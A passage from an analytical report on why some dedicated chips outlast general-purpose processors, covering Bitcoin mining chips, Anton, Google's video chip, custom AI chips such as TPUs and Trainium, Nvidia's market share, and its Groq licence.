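| 16-bit matrix instruction | 128 | 130 | 19% | 1.25 |
| 8-bit integer matrix instruction | 1,024 | 230 | 12% | 0.25 |

Nvidia's matrix instructions have removed most of the advantage that custom chips gained by avoiding instruction overhead. The 16-bit instruction cuts the overhead per operation from 15 picojoules to about 0.23. A custom chip with no overhead would use 130 picojoules where the GPU uses 160, so it could do at most 1.23 times as many operations with the same energy. For the 8-bit instruction, the limit is 1.13 times. Google's first TPU server, by contrast, had 14 to 16 times the performance per watt of a server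 with GPUs that lacked matrix units.

Dally's figures are estimates for a 45-nanometre process, much older than the one Nvidia used for the V100. He also assigns 30 picojoules of overhead to every instruction, but a matrix instruction has to fetch many more numbers than a single multiply-add, so its true overhead may be higher. Dally works for Nvidia, whose product benefits from the comparison.

A more important limitation is that the calculation covers only matrix multiplication, so a custom chip may still save energy in moving data between its memories. Nvidia has been working on data movement too. Its Hopper generation of 2022 added a unit that fetches blocks of data while the tensor cores are calculating, and programs that overlap the two steps in this way multiply matrices about 1.5 times as fast.

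A GPU also has circuits for graphics and other work that AI training doesn't use, which make it larger and more expensive to manufacture. The extra expense is probably small, because processor silicon is only a small part of a leading GPU's production cost.

Adding a specialised unit to a GPU also costs Nvidia much less than designing a separate chip. The unit can use the GPU's existing memory system, links and control circuits, and may be hundreds or thousands of times less complex than the system around it. The GPU's ordinary cores can run the parts of a neural network that are not matrix multiplications. Dally describes the GPU as a platform with "simple places to bolt on" specialised hardware, and lists seven graphics and AI functions that already have dedicated circuits on it.

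One of Dally's examples shows that absorption can be partial. He helped to design a dedicated chip for comparing gene sequences, which did the central calculation about 150,000 times as fast as a CPU. Nvidia later added instructions for this family of algorithms to its Hopper GPUs, which sped up one of the algorithms by at least 4.75 times. The two figures have different baselines, so they do not measure the gap between the chips. But adding a few instructions does not give a GPU the dedicated chip's thousands of units and special memory for that one task.

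Tensor cores have spread from Nvidia's server GPUs to its gaming and embedded ones, and AMD has added similar units to its own GPUs. Nvidia's tensor cores also keep changing, so even customers who stay with Nvidia may have to adapt some code. Sun, Stuijk and colleagues (2022) found that the Ampere generation no longer supported one of the older matrix instructions. Code that used it still ran, but on the ordinary arithmetic units and at about a tenth of the speed.

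The 8087 coprocessor lost its purpose as soon as the 486 absorbed its function, but TPUs have kept spreading in the nine years since GPUs first included tensor cores. The likely reason is that a coprocessor was useless without a CPU, so its buyers already had to pay for a CPU and had no reason to buy a coprocessor once the CPU did the same job. A company that trains on TPUs can do without GPUs for that work and avoid paying Nvidia's profit margin. Tensor cores reduce the TPU's technical lead without making GPUs cheaper, so this reason to use TPUs remains.

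### Nvidia's licence for Groq's inference chip

Nvidia has dealt differently with the LPU (language processing unit), a specialised inference chip designed by Groq, a start-up founded in 2016. The LPU holds a model's parameters in hundreds of megabytes of on-chip memory. Ordinary AI chips keep them in separate memory and lose time reading them when generating text for one user at a time. The LPU's drawback is the number of chips required. A model with 70 billion 8-bit parameters takes up 70 gigabytes, so it would need 140 chips with 500 megabytes each.

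On 24 December 2025, Nvidia agreed to license Groq's technology and build its chip design into future products, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Reaches Technology Licensing Deal With Startup Groq* (2025). Some of Groq's executives moved to Nvidia, but Groq remained an independent company. Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Groq deal* (2025) reports that the licence is non-exclusive, so Groq can also license the technology to others.

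The price of Nvidia's deal with Groq is less certain. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's $20 billion Groq IP deal bolsters AI market domination* reports that Nvidia announced a $20 billion deal, but Constellation Research traces the figure to a CNBC report whose main source was one of Groq's investors. If that figure is right, Nvidia paid nearly three times Groq's earlier valuation of about $7 billion.

The deal has since led to a product, the Groq 3 LPX, which Nvidia now presents as the inference accelerator for Vera Rubin, its latest data-centre platform, according to Sacra's *Groq LPUs Become Nvidia Feature*. An announcement is much weaker evidence than deliveries, and it does not show how many customers want the accelerator.

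Nvidia has absorbed a competitor's design, the LPU, but as a separate accelerator that works alongside the GPU, as the 8087 did beside the CPU. Nvidia has the most to gain from a single chip for everything, yet it has apparently concluded that fast text generation needs a second chip, at least for now. The separate accelerator may become unnecessary if Nvidia later gives its GPUs enough on-chip memory to do the same job. The deal provides little evidence about training chips because, as Tom's Hardware notes, it concerns inference, and Nvidia already dominates training.

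## Dedicated chips that lasted

General-purpose processors have not displaced every dedicated chip. Bitcoin miners, YouTube and a New York laboratory that simulates molecules all rely on chips that do a single job. Specialised circuits also take up most of the area of a phone's main chip.

### Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin is a digital currency without a central bank. People called miners run computers that compete to add each new block of payments to its shared record, and the winner receives new bitcoins. To win, a miner has to find a number that, combined with the block and put twice through a fixed scrambling function called SHA-256, gives a result below a target. Nobody knows a shortcut, so miners try one number after another, and each attempt is called a hash.

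Miners started with CPUs, then moved to GPUs, to field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) and finally to dedicated chips. The energy needed for a billion hashes fell at every step.

| Hardware | Miners' use from | Joules per billion hashes |
|---|---|---|
| CPU | 2009 | 2,385 |
| GPU | 2010 | about 300 |
| FPGA board | 2011 | 45–70 |
| First dedicated chip, 130 nm | early 2013 | 7.6 |
| BitFury's dedicated chip, 55 nm | mid-2013 | 0.8 |
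| Dedicated chips, 16 nm | 2015 | 0.07 |
| Average of 49 mining firms | June 2024 | 0.027 |

Most of these figures follow from the speeds and power consumption in Taylor (2017). The CPU figure comes from Magaki, Khazraee and colleagues (2016), in *ASIC Clouds*. The last row comes from CCAF's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025), a survey of firms that held about half of Bitcoin's computing power. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, gives a similar figure for the latest machines, around 30 watts per trillion hashes per second, which is a roughly 17-fold improvement since late 2014.

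The first dedicated chip was 40 times as energy-efficient as the GPU it replaced, even though it used a 130-nanometre process and the GPU used a far newer 28-nanometre one. Its design more than made up for its much worse transistors. Fuchs and Wentzlaff found that later chips gained mostly from better transistors. Taylor puts the 16-nanometre chips at 100 times the efficiency of the first dedicated chip and 8,000 times that of GPUs, but multiplying his own figures of 40 and 100 gives only 4,000.

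Miners never went back to GPUs because Bitcoin's rules make inefficient hardware unprofitable. The network pays a fixed number of new bitcoins per block and adjusts the difficulty of mining about every two weeks, so that a block takes ten minutes on average however many machines are mining. When some miners install better chips, everyone else's share of the reward falls. At Taylor's electricity price of 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, a GPU doing a billion hashes per second uses $1.44 of electricity a day, while the first dedicated chip uses less than 4 cents. If that much hashing earned 10 cents a day, the GPU would lose money even for an owner who got it for free.

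Dedicated mining chips have lasted as a type, but the same rules quickly made older models worthless. If difficulty kept rising at its average rate since 2009, a machine would earn 57% of its lifetime bitcoins in its first three months. By 2017 there had been more than 37 attempts to design a mining chip. Two American companies, HashFast and CoinTerra, went out of business partly because BitFury had already deployed huge numbers of efficient chips by the time theirs arrived.

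Designing a mining chip cost little compared with what it could earn. ASICMiner, the Chinese start-up behind the first dedicated chip, raised about $160,000 from investors online, and a competitor's masks cost $500,000. According to Magaki and colleagues, a set of masks for a 28-nanometre chip cost about $1.5 million by 2016, roughly what all the world's miners earned in a day. The software was also simple, since the core of a mining program is a loop of a few lines. Several mining companies began to design their own chips and run them in their own data centres, which let them start mining without first packaging and shipping machines to customers.

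### What happened when a currency changed its task

The developers of Monero, another digital currency, wanted people to mine it on ordinary computers, so they changed the calculation to make dedicated chips useless. After a change in April 2018, Monero's hash rate fell by more than 80%, according to CryptoGlobe's *Monero's Hashrate Drops Over 80% After ASIC-Resisting Hard Fork* (2018). Some observers thought all the lost hash rate had come from dedicated chips, while others suspected that some miners had not updated their software. Binance's *Monero Hard Fork* reports that after another change in March 2019, the hash rate fell about 70% within two days. The remaining miners' earnings more than tripled, as expected when the same reward is shared among 30% of the earlier hash rate.

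Monero later adopted RandomX, an algorithm that makes the computer run a series of random instructions. Trail of Bits' *State of the Art Proof-of-Work* (2019) explains that this exploits a CPU's flexibility, and that RandomX also needs a lot of memory, which is expensive on a dedicated chip. A chip that ran RandomX well would have to resemble a CPU. *SoK* (2021), a survey of malware that secretly mines currencies, reported that RandomX had eliminated dedicated miners. The Chinese company Bitmain has since sold a machine for it, but its advantage is far smaller than the thousandfold lead of a Bitcoin chip.

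Making the task complicated but fixed did not keep dedicated chips out. *SoK of Used Cryptography in Blockchain* (2019) describes a decade of mostly failed attempts to exclude them. One cryptocurrency chained eleven different scrambling functions together, and companies still built chips for it. At least two companies also made dedicated chips for Ethereum's algorithm. A designer can handle a complicated calculation as long as it stays the same long enough for the chip to earn back its design cost.

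### Anton and the simulation of molecules

To simulate a protein, a computer calculates the forces on every atom, moves each atom slightly and repeats. Each step covers about 2.5 femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second), because atoms vibrate quickly. Simulating one millisecond, in which some proteins fold or change shape, therefore takes about 400 billion steps. Each step needs the result of the one before, so adding processors can only speed up individual steps, and only until the processors spend more time exchanging data than calculating.

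D. E. Shaw Research, a laboratory financed by the hedge-fund founder David Shaw, has built three generations of a machine called Anton for this job. A full Anton has 512 chips, with dedicated circuits for the forces between atoms and fast direct links between the chips. The laboratory reported these speeds:

- The first Anton, finished in 2008, simulated about 16 microseconds a day on a standard test with 23,558 atoms. Ordinary clusters managed a few hundred nanoseconds at most.
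- Anton 2, from 2014, simulated 85 microseconds a day on the same test, 180 times as much as the fastest general-purpose machine. It took only about 2.5 millionths of a second per step.
- Anton 3, from 2021, was more than 100 times as fast as any other supercomputer then available on a range of molecules.

A single leading GPU of the early 2020s simulated roughly one microsecond a day on the standard test, so even Anton 2 was much faster. These comparisons come mostly from Anton's designers, but the gap is too large for a favourable choice of test to explain.

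Anton's market is tiny. The laboratory uses it for its own scientists' work, including drug design, and has lent machines to the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center for academic research. Ten full machines would need only about 5,000 chips. In Thompson and Spanuth's model, even a chip with a 100-fold speed-up needs a volume of 15,000 to be worth making when general-purpose chips improve slowly.

The model assumes that a user can make up for slower chips by running them for longer or buying more of them, but Anton is valuable to its owner because neither is practical for its simulations. A one-millisecond simulation that takes Anton 2 about 12 days would have taken the fastest general-purpose machine nearly six years, and more processors would not have helped much. Shaw's laboratory is also privately funded, so it doesn't have to recover its costs from sales. Anton therefore shows that a dedicated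 chip can survive without being made in large numbers if someone is willing to pay for results that no other machine can deliver in time, though not that such a chip is profitable.

### Google's video chip

People upload more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute. Google has to convert each video into several sizes and compressed formats so that it plays on any device. Google's engineers designed a chip called the video coding unit for this work and described it in 2021.

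In the paper's comparison, servers with the new chip converted 21 to 33 times as much VP9 video per dollar of total cost, including electricity, as servers with only CPUs. For the older H.264 format, they converted four to seven times as much per dollar as the CPU servers, while a server with four Nvidia GPUs converted 1.5 times as much. Nvidia had already built a small dedicated circuit for H.264 into the GPU, but a buyer who only wanted to convert video also had to pay for the rest of the GPU.

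Magaki and colleagues proposed a rule for when a dedicated chip is worthwhile. If a company spends at least twice the chip's design cost each year on a computation, and the chip would at least halve that spending, building it probably saves money. At exactly those values, the chip repays its design cost in one year. Zhang and colleagues later used the same calculation for their inference chips.

If a company spends ten times a chip's design cost each year on the work the chip would take over, a 1.11-fold improvement repays the design cost within a year. Google has not published what its chip cost to design, so nobody outside the company can confirm that it has paid off. But a 21-fold improvement removes 95% of the old cost. If the design cost were $50 million, to take an illustrative figure, the chip would repay it within a year if Google had been spending at least $53 million a year on the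 work. YouTube's size makes that very likely. Meta, which also handles enormous amounts of video, has designed a similar chip.

Magaki and colleagues also modelled a video chip, and calculated that each operation would cost about 1/8,700 as much as on a CPU. Google measured a far smaller gain from its video chip. The two results are not directly comparable, since the model used a different video format and a desktop CPU, but the difference is a reason to distrust gains that designers have only simulated.

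Compressing video is an unusually stable task, because a video is useful only if millions of existing devices can play its format. The format fixes how to decode a video but leaves some freedom in how to compress it. Google left part of that choice to software, and its engineers kept improving the compression after the chips were in use.

### Phone chips

Phone makers use specialised circuits mainly to save energy, because phones run on small batteries. A phone's main chip may have separate circuits for graphics, photographs, video, encryption and neural networks. Thompson and Spanuth found that general-purpose processors took up only a small share of an iPhone's chip, and that this share had stayed constant or fallen across eight generations.

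Dedicated circuits are affordable in smartphones because the design cost of each one is spread over a huge number of devices. In 2017, people bought five times as many smartphones as PCs. The circuits are also affordable because the phone maker takes on much of the software work. Thompson and Spanuth report that Apple has hundreds of programmers who keep apps compatible across iPhone generations. A developer can write an app that plays video without knowing which circuit will play it.

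However, these circuits share a piece of silicon with the CPU, as the floating-point unit did after Intel absorbed the 8087. A list of survivors that includes them should also include the 8087's function. If only separate chips count, most dedicated circuits in phones belong with the products that general-purpose chips absorbed.

### Survivors and casualties compared

The table compares these four cases with six that ended. The last column shows whether the organisation that pays for the design is also the chip's main user.

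| Case | Size of the gain | Stability of the task | Volume | Pace of the general rival | Software burden | Payer is also the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lasted** | | | | | | |
| Bitcoin chips | 40 times a GPU at first, thousands later | Fixed | Large | Fast | Very low | Increasingly |
| Anton | Over 100 times other supercomputers | High | Tiny | Fast | High, but the designer does the work | Yes |
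| Google's video chip | 4–33 times CPUs, per dollar | High | Large | Slow | Moderate, and Google does the work | Yes |
| Phone circuits | Varies, mainly in energy | High | Enormous | Fast | High, but the phone maker does much of it | Often |
| **Ended** | | | | | | |
| Cray's vector machines | Hundreds of times a minicomputer | High | Tiny | Fast | Moderate | No |
| Lisp machine | Modest | High, but demand collapsed | Small | Fast | Low for Lisp programs | No |
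| 8087 coprocessor | Tens of times | Very high | Large | Fast | Low | No |
| Neural-network chips of the 1990s | About 1,000 times, on the arithmetic only | Low | Small | Fast | High | No |
| PhysX | No reliable figure | Moderate | Small | Fast | High for game developers | No |
| Cell | Large on suitable programs | Low | Enormous | Fast | High for game developers | Partly |

Whether a dedicated chip lasts seems to depend more on how much of the whole job it speeds up than on the size of the gain. The neural-network chips of the 1990s had roughly a thousandfold lead in arithmetic but left much of the program to the CPU, and they disappeared. Google's video chip has lasted with a much smaller lead. Bitcoin chips, which have also lasted, do practically all the work of mining. But Cray's machines did the whole job too, and cheaper processors still overtook them.

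Production volume doesn't generally explain which chips lasted either. Anton has survived with very few chips, while Cell's designers ended the line even though Sony sold more than 80 million PlayStation 3 consoles containing the processor. Volume matters when a chip has to recover its design cost by being cheaper than the alternative, as Google's does, but much less when there is no real alternative.

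Thompson and Spanuth emphasise how quickly general-purpose chips improve. This explains well why other specialised hardware failed, but not why Bitcoin chips and Anton survived while GPUs were improving quickly. Both had large leads, and their designers kept producing new generations. If general-purpose machines improved by 48% a year, they would need about 13 years to close a 180-fold gap, and D. E. Shaw Research replaced Anton 2 after seven years. Redesign alone is not enough, since Cray's company also kept producing new generations.

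A stable task seems almost necessary for a chip with fixed circuits to last. Monero is the best evidence, because its developers changed the task while the market for mining remained, and most of the computing power disappeared within days. But a general-purpose processor can still absorb the function of a chip whose task is stable. Floating-point arithmetic has hardly changed since the 1980s, which made it easy for Intel to build the function of its 8087 coprocessor into the CPU.

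The software burden better distinguishes the chips that lasted from those that didn't if we consider who had to do the programming. For all four chips that lasted, the program was trivial or the organisation behind the chip did most of the programming. Cell and PhysX depended on game developers, who had little reason to rewrite their programs for one company's hardware. The GPU is a clear exception because it relied on outside programmers, but sales to gamers funded it while those programmers learned to use it.

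Having the same organisation pay for the chip and use it comes closest to separating the dedicated chips that lasted from those that failed. Such an owner knows how much work it has for the chip, writes the software once and pays no profit margin to an outside designer. Some of these chips still failed, including Rekursiv, which Linn Products first wanted for automating its own factory, and Dojo, which Tesla designed for its own training. A single owner is not essential either, since Bitmain became one of the two leading makers of Bitcoin chips while selling machines to other miners.

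The most plausible explanation is that a dedicated chip tends to last when one organisation has a large or irreplaceable need for a stable computation, can handle the software itself and keeps redesigning the chip. The owners of Rekursiv and Dojo stopped redesigning them, though this may only be because the chips already looked like a bad investment.

Ten cases can't establish such a rule. Even if each of the six factors had only two values, there would be 64 combinations, so many different rules would fit ten cases equally well. The factors also tend to occur together. A company that uses its own chip usually writes its own software and controls when the task changes, so it's impossible to tell which of these helped most. Most of the entries without numbers are judgements made in hindsight, and knowing how a chip fared can easily affect how stable its task seems or how difficult its software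 seems.

These cases may also be unrepresentative, because people remember conspicuous successes and failures, while companies rarely publicise a chip they designed for internal use and quietly dropped. There may be many more failures like Rekursiv, which would make single ownership look less protective than it does here. The surviving chips could also still be displaced. Cray's vector machines lasted 21 years before a general-purpose design displaced them at the top, and Anton, Bitcoin chips and Google's video chip have not existed that long.

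## Custom AI chips and GPUs in 2026

Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have all designed their own AI chips. Like most of the organisations whose dedicated chips lasted, they have an enormous need for one kind of computation and enough engineers to write the software for it. They still buy Nvidia's GPUs in huge numbers, so for now custom chips are sharing the market with GPUs rather than replacing them.

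### Who designs, makes and uses the chips

*The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) surveys the American programmes. The two Chinese chips are the most prominent of several.

| Chip | Designer | Manufacturer | Main users | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU | Google, with Broadcom and MediaTek | TSMC | Google, Anthropic | Training and inference |
| Trainium | Amazon, with Marvell | TSMC | Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI | Training and inference |
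| Maia | Microsoft, with Marvell | TSMC | Microsoft | Inference |
| MTIA | Meta, with Broadcom | TSMC | Meta | Mainly inference |
| Jalapeño | OpenAI, with Broadcom | TSMC | OpenAI | Inference |
| Ascend | Huawei | Mainly SMIC, in China | Huawei and other Chinese companies | Training and inference |
| Siyuan | Cambricon | Mainly SMIC | Chinese internet companies | Mainly inference |

Three of the five American companies use their own chips mainly or only to run finished models. Microsoft's Maia 200, in use since January 2026, runs OpenAI's GPT-5.2 models and Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Meta has installed hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips for Facebook and Instagram, but trains its leading models on Nvidia's GPUs and has agreed to buy millions more Nvidia chips. OpenAI signed an agreement with Broadcom in October 2025 for 10 gigawatts of custom chips and planned to start installing them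 in the second half of 2026.

Huawei and Cambricon sell their chips to other companies, as Nvidia does. US export controls keep Nvidia's best GPUs out of China, and the Chinese government encourages companies to buy domestic chips. Huawei's and Cambricon's sales are therefore weak evidence that a specialised chip can beat a GPU when buyers have a free choice.

### Which models developers trained on which chips

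Developers often name the kind of chip that trained a model, but rarely say how many they used. The table lists some of the clearer disclosures.

| Model | Training chips | Number disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini | TPU | None for recent versions |
| Anthropic's Claude | Trainium, TPU and Nvidia GPUs | None for individual models |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | Nvidia GB200 | None |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Nvidia H100 | Up to 16,000 |
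| DeepSeek-V3 | Nvidia H800 | 2,048 |
| Apple's 2024 server model | Fourth-generation TPU | 8,192 |
| Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE | Ascend | 6,000 |
| Odyssey-3, a model that simulates physical scenes | Trainium3 | None |

The entry for Odyssey-3 comes from MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Speeds Data Center Builds, Boosts Trainium4 AI Chip Target* (2026), which reports a talk by the developer's chief executive at an Amazon conference. He said Trainium3 gave 3.5 times the performance per dollar, but the article does not name the chip he compared it with.

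Gemini shows that a company can train leading models on custom chips when it controls the chips and the software. Claude is better evidence that custom chips can attract an outside developer, because Anthropic could have bought only GPUs. But Google and Amazon are large investors in Anthropic, so its choice of chips was not purely technical.

### Why estimates of Nvidia's share differ so much

Published figures for Nvidia's share of the AI chip market range from about 60% to over 90%. They can all be roughly right because they measure different things. Suppose that Nvidia sells 60 Blackwell GPUs in some period, and Google receives 40 of its seventh-generation Ironwood TPUs for its own use. Tom's Hardware gives peak 8-bit speeds of about 5,000 trillion operations per second for the GPU and 4,614 trillion for the TPU. As in the earlier break-even calculation, the GPU costs $35,000 and the TPU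 $12,000.

| What is counted | Nvidia | Google | Nvidia's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Peak speed, trillion operations per second | 300,000 | 184,560 | 62% |
| What the buyer paid | $2.1 million | $0.48 million | 81% |
| Revenue from selling AI chips | $2.1 million | None | 100% |

Google earns no sales revenue from a chip it uses itself, and the $12,000 is only what it pays its supplier. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* values TPUs this way, but Epoch AI plans to include the prices outside customers pay as Google sells them more chips. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, estimated that the company's chip business would be worth $50 billion a year if it sold all its chips, including those its own cloud uses, according to Infobae's *Amazon venderá desde fines de 2027 sus chips de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Nobody can check this figure, because Amazon has never sold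 the chips on the open market.

The low estimate, about 60%, comes from Epoch AI and measures computing power. Counting servers gives a somewhat higher share. Tom's Hardware cites a forecast that servers with custom chips will make up 27.8% of AI server shipments in 2026, leaving 72.2% for servers with GPUs, including AMD's. Figures above 90% usually count only revenue from data-centre GPUs, which excludes custom chips. Tom's Hardware's own figure for Nvidia is about 70%, but it doesn't say what that measures.

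In the same forecast, shipments of custom chips grow 44.6% in 2026 and GPU shipments grow 16.1%. If both rates continued, and servers grew in step with chips, servers with custom chips would pass half of AI server shipments in 2031. Growth rates rarely hold that long, but even at these rates custom chips would take years to overtake GPUs.

For most chips, the top of Epoch AI's estimated range is about twice the bottom. Epoch AI is most confident about Nvidia and least confident about Amazon's Trainium. Its estimates cover Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. They leave out Cambricon, and also Microsoft's and Meta's chips because there are far fewer of them than of Google's and Amazon's. These omissions make Nvidia's share look slightly larger than it is.

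Nvidia may be by far the largest seller of AI chips, but the largest owner of AI computing power, Google, relies mostly on its own chips. Epoch AI found that Google's TPUs gave it more AI computing power than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon at the end of 2025. Epoch AI also estimates that these four companies and Oracle together owned 71% of the world total, up from 63% in early 2024.

Nvidia's share of revenue could now fall even if its share of computing power does not, because each TPU that Google sells instead of keeping adds to Google's revenue without increasing the number of chips in the world. *Google escalates Nvidia rivalry with specialised versions of AI chips* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites an analyst forecast that Google's TPU sales will rise from $12 billion in 2026 to more than $135 billion in 2028, excluding chips rented through Google Cloud.

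### Google's separate chips for training and inference

Google's Ironwood chip handled both training and inference, but for the eighth generation Google designed TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for inference. Vahdat explains that chips take much longer to develop than software, so Google has to guess what customers will need by the time a chip is ready. Several years ago it expected demand for inference to rise sharply. AI agents, which take many steps to finish a task and often wait for one another, then made small delays a bigger problem. Google decided that the two kinds of work had become different enough to justify separate chips.

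Comparing each new chip with Ironwood shows what Google gained by separating them.

| | TPU 8t against Ironwood | TPU 8i against Ironwood |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit speed (estimated) | 37% higher | 9% higher |
| High-bandwidth memory | 13% more | 50% more |
| Bandwidth of that memory | 11% lower | 17% higher |
| Memory on the chip itself | The same | Three times as much |
| Largest directly linked group | 4% more chips | 89% fewer chips |

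The training chip reads its memory more slowly than its predecessor. Training reuses each parameter across a large batch of data, so the designers could prioritise arithmetic over memory speed. Text generation rereads the parameters for every new token, along with the KV cache, a store of intermediate results about the text so far. Google sized the inference chip's on-chip memory for the KV caches of current reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer.

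The chips also have different helper units. Gupta and Mugazambi explain that the training chip keeps SparseCore, which fetches the scattered entries from large tables that recommendation systems need. On the inference chip, Google replaced SparseCore with a unit that combines results from different cores and cuts the delay of that step to as little as a fifth.

The networks differ because of mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of the model's many sub-networks, spread over different chips. Any chip may then need to send data to any other, which is slow on the training chip's grid. For training, Google instead added a second network, Virgo, that can connect more than 134,000 of the chips.

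Google says its new training chip provides nearly three times as much computing power per group of chips as Ironwood, but the comparison uses different number formats. The new group performs 121 billion billion operations per second with 4-bit numbers, while Ironwood's performs 42.5 billion billion with 8-bit numbers. Gupta and Mugazambi write that 4-bit numbers double the speed of the new chip's matrix unit, so at 8 bits the new group would be about 1.4 times as fast as Ironwood's. The table's estimates use the same adjustment. Only developers who can train in 4 bits would get the full gain. Google also claims up to 2.7 times as much training per dollar, which may partly depend on the same change of format. Quartz points out that Google has not compared the new chips directly with Nvidia's.

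In November 2026 Google announced two more systems, TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max, neither of which needed a new silicon design. According to Asianet Newsable's *Google Expands AI Hardware Push With 2 New TPU Chips*, the 8tx combines the training chip with AMD's CPUs and a faster network, and can encrypt data while processing it. The 8i Max puts two inference chips in one package for AI applications that handle very long documents or large amounts of code.

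Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* describes the 8tx as optimised for secure inference and "also great for small-scale training". So within seven months Google was offering its training silicon as an inference product, which weakens the case that training needs its own chip. Customers have also hardly tested the split between training and inference chips. Google had promised the first two chips by the end of 2026, but still listed all four systems as "coming soon" after the November announcement.

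Amazon has kept one main chip for both training and running models. Hardwareluxx's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4* (2026) reports that Trainium4, due in the second half of 2027, will again do both. In December 2026 Amazon added a separate chip, Trainium3SR, that only generates text. The ordinary Trainium3 processes the user's request, and Trainium3SR then generates the answer using fast on-chip memory. Amazon says this raises the speed of its Ergo model from about 400 tokens per second to up to 2,200.

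As with Groq's chip, the drawback is limited memory. A whole Trainium3SR system has 512 GB of on-chip memory. Ergo's 1.1 trillion parameters would take up 550 GB even at 4 bits each, which is too much for one system.

Nvidia has similarly added Groq's inference design to its range, while its GPUs continue to handle both training and inference. Apart from Google, the large chip designers have specialised for inference and rely on chips that can do both for training.

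### Sales to outside customers

Google began renting out TPUs in 2018 but only recently started selling them for use in other companies' data centres. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported a limited number of these sales contracts, with the first revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and most of the revenue expected in 2027, according to Hardwareluxx. *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) puts the number of TPU customers, including renters, at nearly 100.

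Several of these customers are very large. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI plans to buy TPUs and that Anthropic has an option to buy up to $150 billion worth between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic could still buy elsewhere. Oracle will offer TPUs to its own cloud customers from 2027. Meta already runs AI models for its products on TPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google's TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*.

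The trading firm Jump Trading is a smaller TPU customer with no stake in Google's success. It tested TPUs for several years before signing a larger contract in about late 2025, and now has thousands of them. Its chief technology officer told The Straits Times that the firm still trains mainly on Nvidia's GPUs, but that a "vocal minority" of its staff really like TPUs for their work. TPUs are very good at some of its tasks and use less power on those.

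Amazon is about a year and a half behind Google in selling its AI chips outside its own cloud. In June 2026 it was discussing sales of its Trainium chips with possible customers, according to ServerNews' *Amazon начала переговоры о продаже своих ИИ-ускорителей Trainium сторонним ЦОД* (2026). In October Jassy said that Amazon planned to start these sales in late 2027. Infobae notes that by the end of November Amazon had published no prices or way to order. TechSpot reports that Amazon's engineers are testing the chips in data centres that Amazon did not build and with other makers' network equipment.

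Jassy also explained why Amazon might prefer not to sell many of its chips. TSMC can supply only so many chips a year, and it allocates them among its customers. Amazon gets its money at once if it sells a chip, but earns more in total if it rents the chip out for five or six years. It expects to reconsider the balance between selling and renting about once a year, so outside buyers can't be sure of a steady supply.

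Trainium's price advantage is smaller once speed is taken into account. TechSpot cites a SemiAnalysis estimate of $20,000 to $25,000 for a Trainium3, compared with about $53,000 for Nvidia's GB200. (The Nvidia figure is well above the $35,000 used earlier, probably because it includes a share of the server rack.) But Trainium3 has only about half the peak 8-bit speed of a Blackwell GPU, so it offers 7% to 33% more peak speed per dollar. After SemiAnalysis included running costs and the speed the chips reach in practice, the advantage was about 14%, according to iDNES.cz's *Amazon dodá své čipy do firemních datových center. Míří na zákazníky Nvidie*.

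For a smaller customer, a 14% saving may not justify the work of switching. iDNES.cz reports that Anthropic assigned dozens of developers in 2025 to get more than a million Trainium chips running, with help from Amazon's staff. One software company gave up on switching despite Amazon's help.

Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026) are more optimistic in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*. They write for SemiAnalysis, and Trainium3 delivered better performance per dollar in its latest inference tests than the GB300, a newer Nvidia system. They think Amazon can sell its chips successfully because its competitors charge large markups. The test results and the markups both suggest that Trainium3 is competitive, but the inference tests do not measure how well it trains models.

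Claims about which company leads in custom chips are hard to compare. In September 2026 the head of Google Cloud said that its TPU sales business was twice the size of its nearest cloud rival's, according to ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое* (2026). Amazon had not yet begun selling Trainium for use in data centres other than its own, so he was presumably counting rented chips too.

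### Companies that gave up or changed course

Intel bought the start-up Nervana in 2016 and developed one chip for training and another for inference. It presented both in November 2019. A month later it bought another AI chip company, Habana Labs, for about $2 billion, and early in 2020 it stopped developing Nervana's training chip. Intel said Habana's products had the advantage of one programmable design for both training and inference. Habana's chips sold badly. Intel missed its 2024 sales target of $500 million for them and partly blamed software that was hard to use.

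Graphcore, a British start-up, sold a chip called the IPU (intelligence processing unit) for training and inference. Investors valued the company at nearly $2.8 billion in 2020, but in 2022 it had revenue of only $2.7 million and lost more than $200 million. It left China in 2023, blaming US export rules, and the Japanese investment company SoftBank bought it in 2024. Graphcore had no large business of its own that needed the chips, so it depended on persuading other companies to switch from Nvidia.

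The IPU's memory was probably another handicap. Its second version had 900 MB on the chip and only much slower memory outside it. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had 175 billion parameters, which take up 350 GB at 16 bits each. Holding them all in on-chip memory would have taken nearly 400 IPUs. Relying on on-chip memory has since become attractive for inference, where Groq and Amazon accept needing many chips in return for speed.

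Tesla's Dojo failed even though Tesla had plenty of training work for it. Its D1 chip did 362 trillion 16-bit operations per second, just over a third of the H100's rate. Tesla disbanded the team in August 2025 to concentrate on the chips for its cars, and about 20 engineers left to found DensityAI, according to Tom's Hardware. But in January 2026, Elon Musk said Tesla would resume work on a third version of Dojo.

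Intel and Tesla gave much the same explanation, that designing one chip for both training and inference was a better use of their engineers than designing two. Google can afford to design two because it uses so many chips, and it reduces the cost by reusing each design in a second product.

### How the survival factors apply now

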